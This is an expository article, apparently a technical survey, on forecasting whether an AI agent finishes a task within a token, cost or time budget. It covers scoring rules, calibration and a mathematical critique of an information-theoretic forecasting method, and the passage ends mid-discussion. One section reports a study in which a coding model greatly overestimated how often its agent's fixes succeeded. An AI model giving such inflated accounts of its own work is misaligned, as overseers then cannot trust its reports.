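# Predicting whether an AI agent can solve a task within a compute and time budget

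## What a forecast of agent success states and how it is scored

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. A coding agent, for example, opens files, edits them, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again until it has something to submit. People now give agents jobs that last for hours, and they pay for the model's work even if it produces nothing usable. They would therefore like to know, before the agent starts, how likely it is to finish and what the attempt will cost. To estimate this, some researchers borrow methods from information theory, the theory of algorithms, educational testing and survival statistics, while others ask the agent itself for a prediction.

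Suppose a web application lets people log in with an empty password, and its owner wants a coding agent to fix the bug within one hour and 2 million tokens. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one, and providers measure and charge for model use by the token. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a similar bug to show how testers set up such a task. The scaffold is the software around the model: the prompts, tools, memory and the loop that runs them. As Anthropic points out, any test of an agent measures the model and scaffold together, so a forecast made for one scaffold may not hold for another.

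The forecast depends on the grader, which decides whether a solution counts. For the login bug, the grader might be two small tests, one for an empty password and one for a missing password. For other tasks, it might be a second language model with a scoring guide, or a person. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, a fix counts as correct only if the failing tests now pass and nothing that worked before has broken. An agent that repairs the login page but breaks the password-reset page would pass the two small tests but fail under the SWE-bench Verified rule.

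### Four kinds of budget

A budget can cap tokens, money, actions or elapsed time. *Setting Limits*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, lists several versions of each cap. For example, a token cap can count all tokens or only those the model writes. These counts differ greatly for agents, because the scaffold usually sends the whole history back to the model at every step. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that this input text makes up most of the cost of coding runs.

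A token cap doesn't determine the dollar cost either. One sample price list in the manual lists $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, 2 million tokens cost between $4 and $20, depending on the mix of input and output. This range ignores caching, which changes the rates.

Actions are usually counted in turns, where a turn is one call to the model. A single turn often adds several messages to the conversation, so a cap of N messages often allows fewer than N turns. Elapsed time can be measured as clock time or as working time, which excludes waits such as those for an overloaded provider. A forecast in clock time therefore depends partly on how busy the provider will be.

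Converting one kind of budget into another takes data from real runs, because the result depends on how fast and how wordy the agent is. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) needed such conversions to compare published benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. In their runs, a limit of 250 turns on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million tokens, and a limit of 3.3 hours on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, to about 7.3 million.

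### Time-to-success

The quantity to predict is the time-to-success, T, which is the amount of resources the agent has used when the grader first accepts a solution. T is infinite if the grader never accepts one. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) defines T in interactions, but the same definition works for tokens, dollars or hours.

T varies from run to run even when nothing about the job changes. Bai and colleagues ran each of 500 coding tasks four times per model. On average the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another on the same task. A single predicted number will therefore often miss, and the natural form for a forecast is a probability:

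P(T ≤ B | task, agent, scaffold, grader)

where B is the budget. The login bug has two caps, so its forecast is the probability that T is at most 2 million tokens *and* at most one hour. That can't exceed the smaller of the two separate probabilities.

Varying the budget B gives a success curve, F(B) = P(T ≤ B), which starts at zero, never falls, and levels off at the probability that the agent succeeds at all. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the curve from finished runs by scoring each run 0 until its first accepted solution and 1 from then on, then averaging the scores at each token count. Suppose the agent tries the login bug ten times, with each run capped at 10 million tokens. If three runs succeed within 2 million tokens and three more succeed before the cap, the estimated curve is 0.3 at 2 million and 0.6 at 10 million.

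The other four runs are *censored*, meaning they show only that T is above 10 million tokens. Inspect still scores a run that hits its limit, nearly always as incorrect. That score is fair if the question is whether the agent finishes within the limit, but it is weak evidence of what the agent would do with a higher limit. A run cut off at 1 million tokens can't settle a forecast about success within 2 million.

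A forecast has to specify which submissions count and whether somebody checks each one as it arrives. "First accepted solution" assumes that somebody does. In one of their two test conditions, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right, let it resubmit up to 999 times, and stopped at the first correct one. The owner of the web application probably has no such checker. In that case, the agent announces that it is done and stops, and T is finite only if that one submission was good. When the team rescored its runs without feedback by the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

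### Three meanings of "can it do this?"

Someone who asks whether the agent can fix the bug may want to know whether it could ever succeed, whether it will succeed on one attempt, or whether it will succeed within the budget. If the curve for the ten runs above levels off at 0.6, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, each with a generous limit, is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The chance is 60% for one attempt with the same limit and 30% for one attempt with 2 million tokens.

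Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. Here, pass^k is about 8% for k = 5. McFadyen and colleagues separate *reach* (the share of tasks the model solves in at least two independent runs), *reliability* (how often it solves the tasks within its reach) and *efficiency* (how many tokens those solutions take).

The 99% figure depends on 60% being the agent's chance of solving this particular bug. If 60% is instead its average over many bugs, the agent might solve six in ten every time and never solve the rest, so four more attempts would add nothing. You can't tell from a benchmark average alone which case applies.

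The expected resources needed to solve a task are also a poor substitute for the probability of solving it within the budget. Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, counts a problem as solvable when the budget covers the expected resources needed to solve it. If half of all runs need 1 million tokens and the other half need 5 million, the average is 3 million. A budget of 2 million fails this test, although half the runs would succeed. If some runs would never succeed, the expected value of T is infinite and every budget fails the test.

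### What the forecaster already knows

How good a forecast can be depends heavily on the evidence available beforehand. In the case with the least evidence, the forecaster has no runs, only the bug report, the code and whatever is public about the agent. A forecaster can estimate the agent's strength from its runs on other tasks, or the bug's difficulty from other agents' runs on this task, but neither set of runs is enough to estimate both. The most direct evidence is a few runs of this agent on this task.

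Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, took records of which coding agents had solved which tasks, hid part of them, and tried to predict the hidden part. They hid a random set of tasks in one setting, a set of agents in another, scattered agent–task pairs in a third, and an entire benchmark in the hardest. The new agents were always new combinations of a model and a scaffold that already appeared separately in the records, and the method gives no forecast for a model that nobody has tested.

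Even one trial run can make a cost forecast much more accurate. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that predictions of an unseen task's token spend, under other task descriptions and reasoning settings, had a typical error of 36% after a single run costing eleven cents, compared with 161% without any measurement. One run is much less informative about the success rate. A forecaster who starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely moves from an estimate of 1/2 to 2/3 after one success, and to 4/5 after three out of three.

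### Why a benchmark score is not enough

The main reason to forecast an agent's success on a task, even when a benchmark gives a success rate, is that the rate is an average over other tasks. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding, another as the fog gets thicker, and two fail in patterns that no simple rule captures. A passenger about to cross foggy mountains needs to know which system is in the car, because the average doesn't show how each one handles those conditions. The paper also argues that predictability should take priority over performance, since safe operation and legal liability both depend on whether someone could have foreseen a failure. Most users of agents can justify forecasting without that stronger claim. The owner of the login bug, for example,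 needs a forecast because no benchmark includes that bug.

Running the agent to find out whether it succeeds is often reasonable, but it costs money. Bai and colleagues note that users learn the cost of a job only when it ends and pay even if it fails. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of an evaluation on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500.

Some tasks, such as developing a biological weapon, are also too dangerous to have an agent try. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends testing safe stand-in tasks instead, but notes that the results don't always carry over. It proposes measuring how similar tasks are. Before researchers extend findings from a stand-in to dissimilar tasks, the stand-in must predict results well on tasks within a set range of similarity, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in new data. That threshold is low for a decision about weapons,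 because almost three quarters of the variation could go unexplained.

### Calibration, the Brier score and AUC

A single run cannot show that a 70% forecast was wrong, so scoring requires many forecasts and their outcomes. The outcome y is 1 if the agent solves the task within the budget and 0 otherwise.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among all the jobs given a probability p, a fraction p succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a forecaster who always gives the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which jobs will fail.

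The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ (1 for success, 0 for failure), or (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)². A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures, plus ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the overall success rate.

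*AUC* (also written AUROC) measures only how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) applies this formula to agents' stated probabilities. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Here are three invented forecasters on the same five jobs:

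| Job | Solved within budget? | Overconfident | Constant | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-password bug | yes | 95% | 40% | 75% |
| Broken page link | no | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong time zone | yes | 85% | 40% | 45% |
| Memory leak | no | 80% | 40% | 15% |
| Move to a new database | no | 70% | 40% | 5% |
| Average forecast (actual rate: 40%) | | 84% | 40% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
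| AUC (higher is better) | | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Two successes and three failures make six success-failure pairs. The overconfident forecaster orders five of them correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. It ranks the jobs well, but its forecasts average 84% when only 40% of the jobs succeeded, and its Brier score is worse than the constant forecaster's. The forecasts in the last column are lower but in the same order, so the AUC is unchanged, and the Brier score improves to 0.15.

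Suppose each run costs $10 and each fix is worth $30, so a run is worth launching when its chance of success is above one third. The overconfident and constant forecasters both launch all five jobs and come out $10 ahead. The rescaled forecaster launches three and comes out $30 ahead. The first and last columns are equally good for picking the single most promising job.

Many papers also report the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, they group the forecasts into bins, take the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Lin and colleagues warn that the result depends on the bins, and the table shows how large the effect can be with little data. The rescaled column has an ECE of 0 with one bin and 0.32 with ten, but its five forecasts are far too few to establish calibration.

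Calibration can also be good when ranking is poor. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had GPT-5.2-Codex judge finished fixes by an agent built on the same model, for 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Its average estimate of success was 73%, the true rate was 35%, and the AUC was 0.58. Passing the estimates through a fitted S-shaped curve cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. Such a curve preserves the order of the estimates, so they still barely separated good fixes from bad ones. The model made these judgments after the run, but advance forecasts are scored the same way. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds agents' stated confidence usable for ranking, but also concludes that it needs such a correction before anyone reads it as a probability. The correction requires outcomes from earlier runs, so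 a forecaster with no runs can't apply it.

An AUC well above 0.5 can also mislead when a study pools many agents. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues tested a baseline that predicts each agent's average success rate for every new task. It reached an AUC of 0.72 purely by separating strong agents from weak ones. It would be useless to someone with one agent and a list of bugs, because it would give every bug the same number and have an AUC of 0.5. Another baseline, which predicts each task's solve rate among other agents, reached 0.85 for new agents. The two tests hid different data, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that other agents' results on a task can predict an agent's success better than its own results on other tasks.

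## Estimating cost from the information a solution requires

A forecaster with no earlier runs to average may still know what the agent has to find out. Suppose the login bug is in one of eight files, and each test can rule out half of the remaining files. The forecaster can then calculate, without running the agent, that three tests will find the file. In December 2025, Lutati proposed a general forecast based on the same arithmetic, called the Agent Capability Problem. The forecaster estimates how much information a solution requires, divides by how much each action supplies, and checks whether the budget allows that many actions.

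This method needs no record of past runs, but it has serious flaws. For example, one of its definitions implies that opening a lock with a million possible codes should take one guess. Part of the method can be repaired.

### Entropy and information gain

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If X can take several values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its *entropy* is

H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

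A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely files has log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Entropy is lower when one outcome is much more likely than the rest. A yes/no question whose answer is "no" 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, and a question whose answer is certain has an entropy of 0.

*Mutual information*, or information gain, is the average drop in the entropy of X once you learn something else, Y:

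I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Asking whether the bug is in the first four of the eight files gains exactly 1 bit, because either answer leaves four possible files. Asking about one particular file gains only 0.54 bits on average. A "yes" would remove all 3 bits of uncertainty, but seven times out of eight the answer is "no", which removes only 0.19 bits. Errors also lower the gain, so a test of the first four files that gives the wrong result 10% of the time supplies 0.53 bits instead of 1.

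A yes/no answer supplies at most 1 bit on average, so no sequence of yes/no questions can find the file in fewer than three questions on average. The Agent Capability Problem attempts to establish a similar guarantee for agents.

### From bits to a budget

The forecast has three inputs. I_total is the information that a solution requires, I_s is the information gained per action, and C_s is the cost per action. The predicted cost is

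C_effective = (I_total / I_s) × C_s

If a task requires 20 bits of information, and each action supplies half a bit and costs 10 cents, the agent should need 40 actions and $4. Lutati counts the task as solvable if the budget is at least this cost, C_effective, so $5 is enough but $3 is not.

The same quantities can guide the agent during the search. At each step, it picks the action with the highest expected information per unit of cost. Lutati notes that this principle is much older than the Agent Capability Problem. Researchers use it in active learning to choose which examples to pay someone to label, and in Bayesian optimization to choose which expensive experiment to run next. Using the ratio before the search, to decide whether to begin, is new.

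To get numbers for a real problem, Lutati models the unknown with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every candidate. The forecaster simulates the possible results of each action, computes how much each result would reduce the entropy, and averages over the best actions. Small errors in these estimates can matter a lot, because the prediction is the entropy divided by the gain per action. If the 20 bits might be off by 2 and the half bit by 0.1, the prediction of 40 actions could be anything from 30 (18 / 0.6) to 55 (22 / 0.4).

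### The lower bound

Lutati proves that, under certain assumptions, the average cost is at least C_effective. Lutati models a search as a running total of information, Sₙ = X₁ + … + Xₙ, where Xᵢ is the information from the i-th action. The search ends at N, the first n for which Sₙ reaches I_total. N is the time-to-success in actions if having enough information is the same as having solved the task. The two differ slightly for the login bug, because the agent must still write the fix after it finds the file.

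There are three assumptions:

1. **Independence.** The wording is that outcomes are "conditionally independent given history". The proof needs something more specific: the i-th action has a fixed average gain μᵢ, whatever the earlier actions turned up.
2. **Bounded second moments.** The average of Xᵢ² never exceeds some fixed number M₂. This excludes actions whose gains vary without limit.
3. **Diminishing returns.** The average gains never rise, so μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₃ and so on, and they never fall below some positive number μ_inf. The gain per action in the formula, I_s, is the first one, μ₁.

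The proof is short. When the search stops, the agent has collected at least I_total bits, so the average amount collected is at least I_total. That average also equals the average of μ₁ + … + μ_N, the expected gains of the actions taken. (This is a standard theorem about sums that stop at a random time. It applies because the decision to stop depends only on gains already seen.) No term in the sum is larger than μ₁, so the sum is at most μ₁ × N. Putting these together:

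I_total ≤ E[S_N] = E[μ₁ + … + μ_N] ≤ μ₁ E[N]

Dividing by μ₁ gives E[N] ≥ I_total / μ₁, and multiplying by the cost per action gives the bound on cost.

The third assumption matters most here. If later actions can be more informative than the first, the last inequality fails, and the search may require much less than the "lower bound". The lock below is an example.

Even where the bound holds, it is a poor basis for the solvability rule, because the rule treats a lower bound on the average as an estimate of the average. The true average could be a hundred times higher than C_effective, so a budget above C_effective implies very little about whether the agent can solve the task.

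The trouble comes partly from Lutati's inconsistent definition of C_effective: it is first the expected cost of the best policy, then I_total divided by the average gain over the run, and in the proof I_total divided by the first gain. A 20-bit search takes 30 actions if the first ten supply 1 bit each and the rest supply half a bit each. Dividing by the first gain predicts 20 actions. Dividing by the average gain, two thirds of a bit, gives the correct 30, but you only know that average once you know how long the run is.

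### The upper bound and Lorden's inequality

To limit the cost from above, Lutati has to deal with overshoot. If the last action takes the total from 19.8 bits to 20.6 when the task requires 20, the overshoot R is 0.6 bits. The average amount collected is therefore I_total + E[R]. Since every action supplies at least μ_inf on average, μ_inf × E[N] can't exceed that amount, and any limit on the overshoot becomes a limit on the number of actions. Lutati takes the average overshoot to be at most M₂/μ_inf, which gives

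E[N] ≤ I_total / μ_inf + M₂ / μ_inf²

*On Excess Over the Boundary* (Lorden, 1970) is the source for the overshoot limit, but the proof misapplies its main theorem. The theorem assumes that gains are independent and *identically distributed*, meaning that every action draws its gain from the same distribution. If the gains are also never negative, the average overshoot is at most E[X²]/E[X]. An agent with diminishing returns draws its gains from different distributions, so the theorem doesn't apply.

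Lorden extended the result to some other cases. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, the extension limits the ratio of the average squared gain to the average gain and relies on sub-additivity, which means that collecting a + b bits takes no longer on average than collecting a bits and then, in a fresh search, b bits. *An Alternative Proof of Lorden's Renewal Inequality* (Carlsson and Nerman, 1986) uses the same property in a one-page proof for identically distributed gains. Such gains always have this property, because an agent that has already collected a bits continues exactly as a fresh one would.

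This property can fail when returns diminish. In the 30-action search above, the first 10 bits take ten actions and the next 10 take twenty, while two fresh 10-bit searches would take twenty actions in total.

The upper bound itself can fail, so the problem is not just a gap in the proof. In one counterexample, a task requires 2.1 bits. The first action supplies 2 bits with probability 90% and 12 bits with probability 10%. Every later action supplies either 6 bits or nothing, with equal probability. All gains are independent, and every action has an average gain of 3 bits and an average squared gain of 18, so all three assumptions hold. The formula gives an upper bound of 2.1/3 + 18/9 = 2.7 on the average number of actions. But the agent finishes on the first action 10% of the time and otherwise needs two more on average, so the true average is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

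The violation is slight and the numbers are artificial, but a larger constant wouldn't fix it, because a longer sequence of actions designed the same way can push the average overshoot past any fixed limit. The overshoot grows only with the logarithm of the information required, though.

Correct bounds exist for unequal gains. *Inequalities on the overshoot beyond a boundary for independent summands* (Spouge, 2007) derives some for independent gains with differing distributions. *On Lorden's Inequality and Renewal-Type Processes with Dependent Inter-renewal Times* (Kalimulina and Zverkina, 2025) also allows the gains to depend on each other. Its theorem has an extra condition, roughly that the running total lands in any given range no more often than it would in a simpler comparison process. The paper stresses that limits on the individual gains don't guarantee this, so the condition has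 to be checked for each application. The theorem also assumes that every gain is positive, while real agents often take actions that yield no information. When the gains are identically distributed, its bound is 1.5 times the classical one.

For agents there is an easier repair. Suppose no action can ever supply more than M bits. Before the last action the total was still below I_total, so the overshoot can't exceed M, and

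E[N] ≤ (I_total + M) / μ_inf

If a task requires 20 bits and each action provides at least half a bit on average and never more than 1 bit, the agent needs at most 42 actions on average. Deriving this bound doesn't require a theorem about overshoot.

### A budget for 95% confidence

The most useful result in the Agent Capability Problem bounds the chance of finishing within a budget, rather than the average cost. The bound again assumes that every gain lies between 0 and M bits.

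After n actions, the agent has collected at least n × μ_inf bits on average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a sum of independent, bounded quantities falls far below its average. Applied here, the chance that the agent is still short of I_total after n actions is at most

exp(−2(n μ_inf − I_total)² / (n M²))

once n μ_inf is larger than I_total. Lutati sets this chance to δ and solves for n. The following number of actions is enough to finish with probability at least 1 − δ:

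n = I_total/μ_inf + (M²/2μ_inf²) ln(1/δ) + √((I_total M²/2μ_inf³) ln(1/δ))

For the same task (20 bits, with at least half a bit and at most 1 bit per action) at 95% confidence, the three terms are 40, 6.0 and 15.5. They total 61.5, so the agent should get 62 actions, rather than the 40 suggested by dividing 20 by 0.5. The formula is a simplification that gives slightly more actions than necessary; solving the Hoeffding expression exactly gives 59. For 99% confidence, the formula gives 69.

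Suppose each action supplies either a full bit or nothing, with equal chances. The agent then finishes within 40 actions about 56% of the time and within 51 actions 95% of the time. The bound of 62 is therefore moderately cautious, whereas the solvability rule would approve a budget of 40, with which the agent fails almost half the time.

Lutati also gives a shorter version of the bound, in which the reserve added to I_total/μ_inf is proportional to ln(1/δ). This version omits the square-root term, which accounts for 15.5 of the 21.5 extra actions in this example. Because that term grows with the size of the task, large jobs call for the full formula.

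The independence assumption matters less here than elsewhere. Azuma's extension of Hoeffding's inequality gives the same result for dependent gains, as long as each action's expected gain is at least μ_inf *whatever has happened before*. This condition is hard for a language-model agent to meet. A coding agent that misreads an error message may run the same failing command twenty times and learn nothing. If there is any chance of getting stuck this way, μ_inf is zero and the required budget is infinite. The bound therefore accounts for bad luck only in an agent that keeps making progress.

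### A lock with a million codes

So far we have taken I_total as given. We can check whether the definitions produce a sensible value for it using a lock with a million equally likely codes, exactly one of which opens it.

Lutati defines I_total as the entropy of the "goal indicator", a yes/no variable that records whether a candidate is a solution. If a fraction p of candidates are solutions,

I_total = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

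This is the uncertainty about whether *one* candidate works. It peaks at 1 bit, when half of all candidates are solutions, and falls towards zero as solutions become rarer. It is 0.47 bits when one candidate in ten works, 0.08 when one in a hundred does, and 0.0000214 for the lock. The formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so a lock that opens for every code *except* one would count as just as hard as a lock that opens for only one. Right after the formula, the paper states that problems with rare solutions require more information than problems with abundant ones, but the formula implies the opposite when fewer than half of all candidates are solutions.

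The definition of I_s uses the same yes/no variable, and testing a code settles whether that code works. One test therefore supplies 0.0000214 bits, which is all the information the task supposedly requires. The ratio of information required to information per test is 1, so the method predicts that opening the lock will take one test.

The obvious fix is to measure uncertainty about which code is correct, which is log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits. Suppose first that the agent can ask yes/no questions about the code, such as whether it is above 500,000. Each question that halves the range supplies 1 bit, so the agent should need about 20 questions. This prediction is correct, since the best strategy needs 19 or 20, depending on the code.

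With an ordinary lock, though, the agent can only enter a code and see whether the lock opens. The first test again supplies 0.0000214 bits, and dividing 19.9 bits by that gives about 932,500 tests. This is supposed to be a lower bound on the average, but an agent that tries the codes without repeating any finds the right one after about 500,000 tests on average.

| What "total information" measures | What the agent can do | Total bits | Bits from first action | Predicted actions | True average |
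|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one code works | Test a code | 0.0000214 | 0.0000214 | 1 | about 500,000 |
| Which code works | Ask questions that halve the range | 19.9 | 1 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Which code works | Test a code | 19.9 | 0.0000214 | about 932,500 | about 500,000 |

The last prediction fails because the information gained per test rises. Each wrong code shortens the list, which makes the next test more likely to succeed and therefore more informative. With half the codes gone, a test supplies almost twice as much information as the first one did. With ten codes left it supplies 0.47 bits, and with two left it supplies a full bit. Searching by elimination, which is very common, therefore violates the assumption of diminishing returns throughout. A coding agent that rules out suspect files one by one does the same on a smaller scale.

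### What survives a charitable reading

The yes/no definition is probably a slip. In the paper's pseudocode, Lutati computes the entropy of a distribution over candidates, which is the repaired version. That version also fits the remark about rare solutions. If a fraction p of the codes open the lock and nothing distinguishes them in advance, log₂(1/p) is a natural measure of the information the agent must find. This is 19.9 bits if one code in a million works and about 10 bits if a thousand in a million do. With this definition, the formula for C_effective makes sense and the halving example is correct.

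The lower bound must then divide by the largest expected gain that any action could supply at any point in the search, rather than by the first action's gain. The same proof works without assuming diminishing returns. For the ordinary lock, the largest possible gain is one bit, which is available when two codes remain, so the bound is 20 tests. This bound is correct but useless as a forecast, because the real average is 500,000 tests.

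Counting the possible answer sequences gives something closer to a forecast. After q yes/no answers, the agent can have seen at most 2^q different sequences, so it can submit at most 2^q different codes. With one submission, its chance of being right is at most 2^q divided by a million. Ten answers allow a success rate of at most about 0.1%, and seventeen allow at most about 13%. Unlike C_effective, this is a limit on the success curve itself, and it holds for every strategy.

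This bound is weak for real agents because their actions return more than yes/no answers. A coding agent runs a test and receives a page of text. If the page has 2,000 characters and each supplies even one bit, a single action could in principle deliver 2,000 bits, far more than it takes to identify one file out of a million. The bound then allows success after one action. The main obstacle is usually working out what the page implies, which the bound doesn't account for.

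There is also no obvious way to get the inputs for a task like the login bug. The candidates are all possible edits to the code, and the forecaster would need the probability that each one is correct. The forecaster could instead measure the information required relative to the language model. If one in eight of the model's proposed fixes passes the tests, the task requires log₂ 8, or 3 bits. But finding that rate requires generating fixes with the model and testing them. The forecaster can then work directly from the success rate for single attempts, since converting it into bits adds no information.

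The method suits tasks where someone can list the candidates, assign them probabilities and say in advance what each action might reveal. Finding the commit that introduced a bug is a good example, because an agent can repeatedly test the middle commit and discard half of the remaining history. With 1,000 commits and a reliable test, ten tests are enough. Most jobs people give agents don't have that structure.

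### Measuring a slope

Only one of Lutati's two experiments involves a language model. In it, an agent must find the slope a of a line y = ax, where a lies between −2 and 2. At each step it chooses a point x between −3 and 3, receives y with random noise added, and gives its current estimate of the slope. The model sees all earlier measurements. The forecast comes from a Gaussian process, and Lutati repeated the comparison at several noise levels.

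The results appear only as a graph, and the paper doesn't identify the language model or give the number of runs. According to Lutati, the forecast was always below the number of steps the agent took, and the gap widened as the noise increased.

The text also omits how accurate the final estimate had to be, which affects the amount of information required. If the slope is spread evenly from −2 to 2, locating it within an interval 0.1 wide takes about 5.3 bits, and within an interval 0.01 wide about 8.6 bits. The entropy formula in the pseudocode doesn't determine the amount either, because its value for a continuous quantity changes with the units. The slope's entropy is 2 bits over this range, but 1 bit if the unit is doubled so that the range runs from −1 to 1.

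Lutati links the widening gap to the overshoot term in the upper bound. A calculation for an ideal agent suggests a simpler cause. Suppose the slope follows a bell curve with the same variance as an even spread from −2 to 2, and the agent always measures at x = 3, where the signal is strongest. Let it stop when the standard deviation of its estimate falls to 0.1, which takes about 3.5 bits. The forecast divides this by the gain from the first measurement:

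| Noise (standard deviation) | Bits from first measurement | Predicted measurements | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 45 |

The gap comes from the falling gains, since overshoot is negligible here and this agent makes no mistakes. At noise level 1, the first measurement supplies 1.9 bits, the second 0.5 and the third 0.3. The lower bound is valid because returns diminish, but it is a bad estimate for hard problems because it assumes that every measurement supplies as much information as the first. The gains also keep falling towards zero, so there is no positive μ_inf, and the upper bound doesn't apply unless someone caps the number of measurements.

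If the language-model agent behaved at all like this ideal one, a graph with the forecasts below the results is little evidence of how well the agent performed, because a competent agent and an incompetent one would both have produced it.

### Colouring graphs

The other experiment reports proper numbers but doesn't use a language model. The task is to give each vertex of a random graph one of three colours so that no two connected vertices match. Lutati compared three search programs, all of which colour one vertex at a time and backtrack when they reach a dead end. The first chooses vertices and colours at random, the second greedily starts with the vertices that have the most connections, and the third uses the information estimate to decide what to colour next. The cost is the number of partial colourings that the program examines before it finds a valid colouring of the whole graph.

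Across 750 graphs, the prediction was never higher than the actual cost. The averages were as follows:

| Vertices | Chance that two vertices connect | Random program | Greedy program | Information-guided program | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 9.16 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 13.64 | 10.16 | 10.00 | 10 |
| 12 | 0.35 | 27.34 | 13.10 | 13.04 | 12 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 47.40 | 18.58 | 18.34 | 15 |
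| 15 | 0.41 | 39.46 | 18.08 | 16.46 | 15 |

In every row, the prediction equals the number of vertices, probably because both inputs are multiples of 1.58 bits, the information needed to choose one of three colours. Choosing colours for 8 vertices takes 8 × 1.58 bits, so if each step supplies 1.58 bits, the prediction is 8 steps however the vertices are connected. A program that colours one vertex at a time needs at least as many steps as there are vertices. The "lower bound" therefore couldn't have failed on any of the 750 graphs, and its perfect record is no evidence for the theory behind it.

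Lutati concludes that the prediction accurately captures the graphs' relative difficulty. The prediction rises with graph size, but so would a count of the vertices. The two groups of 15-vertex graphs are a better test because they differ only in density. The prediction is 15 for both groups, although their costs differ for all three programs. Lutati also writes that the gap between cost and prediction tends to grow with density, but between these two groups it shrinks as density increases, from 3.34 to 1.46 for the information-guided program.

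The forecast also doesn't distinguish between agents, which is strange for a measure of agent capability. On the sparser 15-vertex graphs, it predicted a cost of 15 for both the information-guided program and the random one, but the actual costs were 18 and 47. The information estimate works somewhat better as a search method than as a forecast. It matched or beat the greedy program in every group, although the largest reduction in cost was about 9%.

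The experiment also can't test the solvability verdict. Lutati discarded every graph without a valid three-colouring, and the programs searched without a budget until they succeeded. The data therefore contain no failures, so we can't compute an AUC or check whether the tasks the rule approves are the ones agents finish.

Graph colouring is an odd choice for a theory of missing information. The program has the whole graph from the start, and the graph alone determines which colourings are valid, so the program lacks computation rather than information. Lutati also conflates the two elsewhere, by assigning infinite required information to approximations that are computationally hard to find. On a finite problem, neither the yes/no definition nor the repaired one can give an infinite value, and a program with enough time could check every candidate.

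## Estimating cost from the computation a problem requires

Suppose an agent has to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given 617-digit number. Only one pair works, and an agent with unlimited computing power could find it without any more information. But no publicly known method could find it on ordinary computers within a human lifetime. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, depends on this difficulty.

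The information estimate fails here. Once the forecaster has read the number, the answer has an entropy of 0 bits, as it does for the task "factor 15". No action can reduce an entropy of zero, so the estimate divides zero by zero. The forecaster could ignore the number and count the bits needed to single out one prime of the right size, which is about 1,000. The estimate would then be about 1,000 yes/no questions, such as whether the smaller prime is above a certain value, but nobody knows how to answer them without factoring the number.

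### Hard problems that lack no information

When an approximate solution is NP-hard to find, Lutati treats the required information as infinite, which would put the solution beyond any budget. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the cheapest round trip through a set of cities, is a simple test of this rule. If the costs can be any numbers, such as ticket prices, getting within any fixed factor of the cheapest trip is NP-hard, so the rule assigns infinite information to every version of the task. But ten cities allow only 181,440 round trips, and a laptop can calculate the price of every one in about a second. Identifying one trip takes at most 17.5 bits, and someone with the price list already has all the information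 needed to find the cheapest.

NP-hardness describes how the time for the worst cases grows as problems get larger, but it doesn't give how much computation any one task needs. The 617-digit number can't be factored in practice because the computation would take too long, so a forecast has to include the agent's computing power.

### Information that a limited reasoner can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this limit into the definition of information. They start with a set V of predictors that the reasoner is able to run. Each predictor f reads the input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible answer y. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best available predictor:

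H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the reasoner gets to see X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

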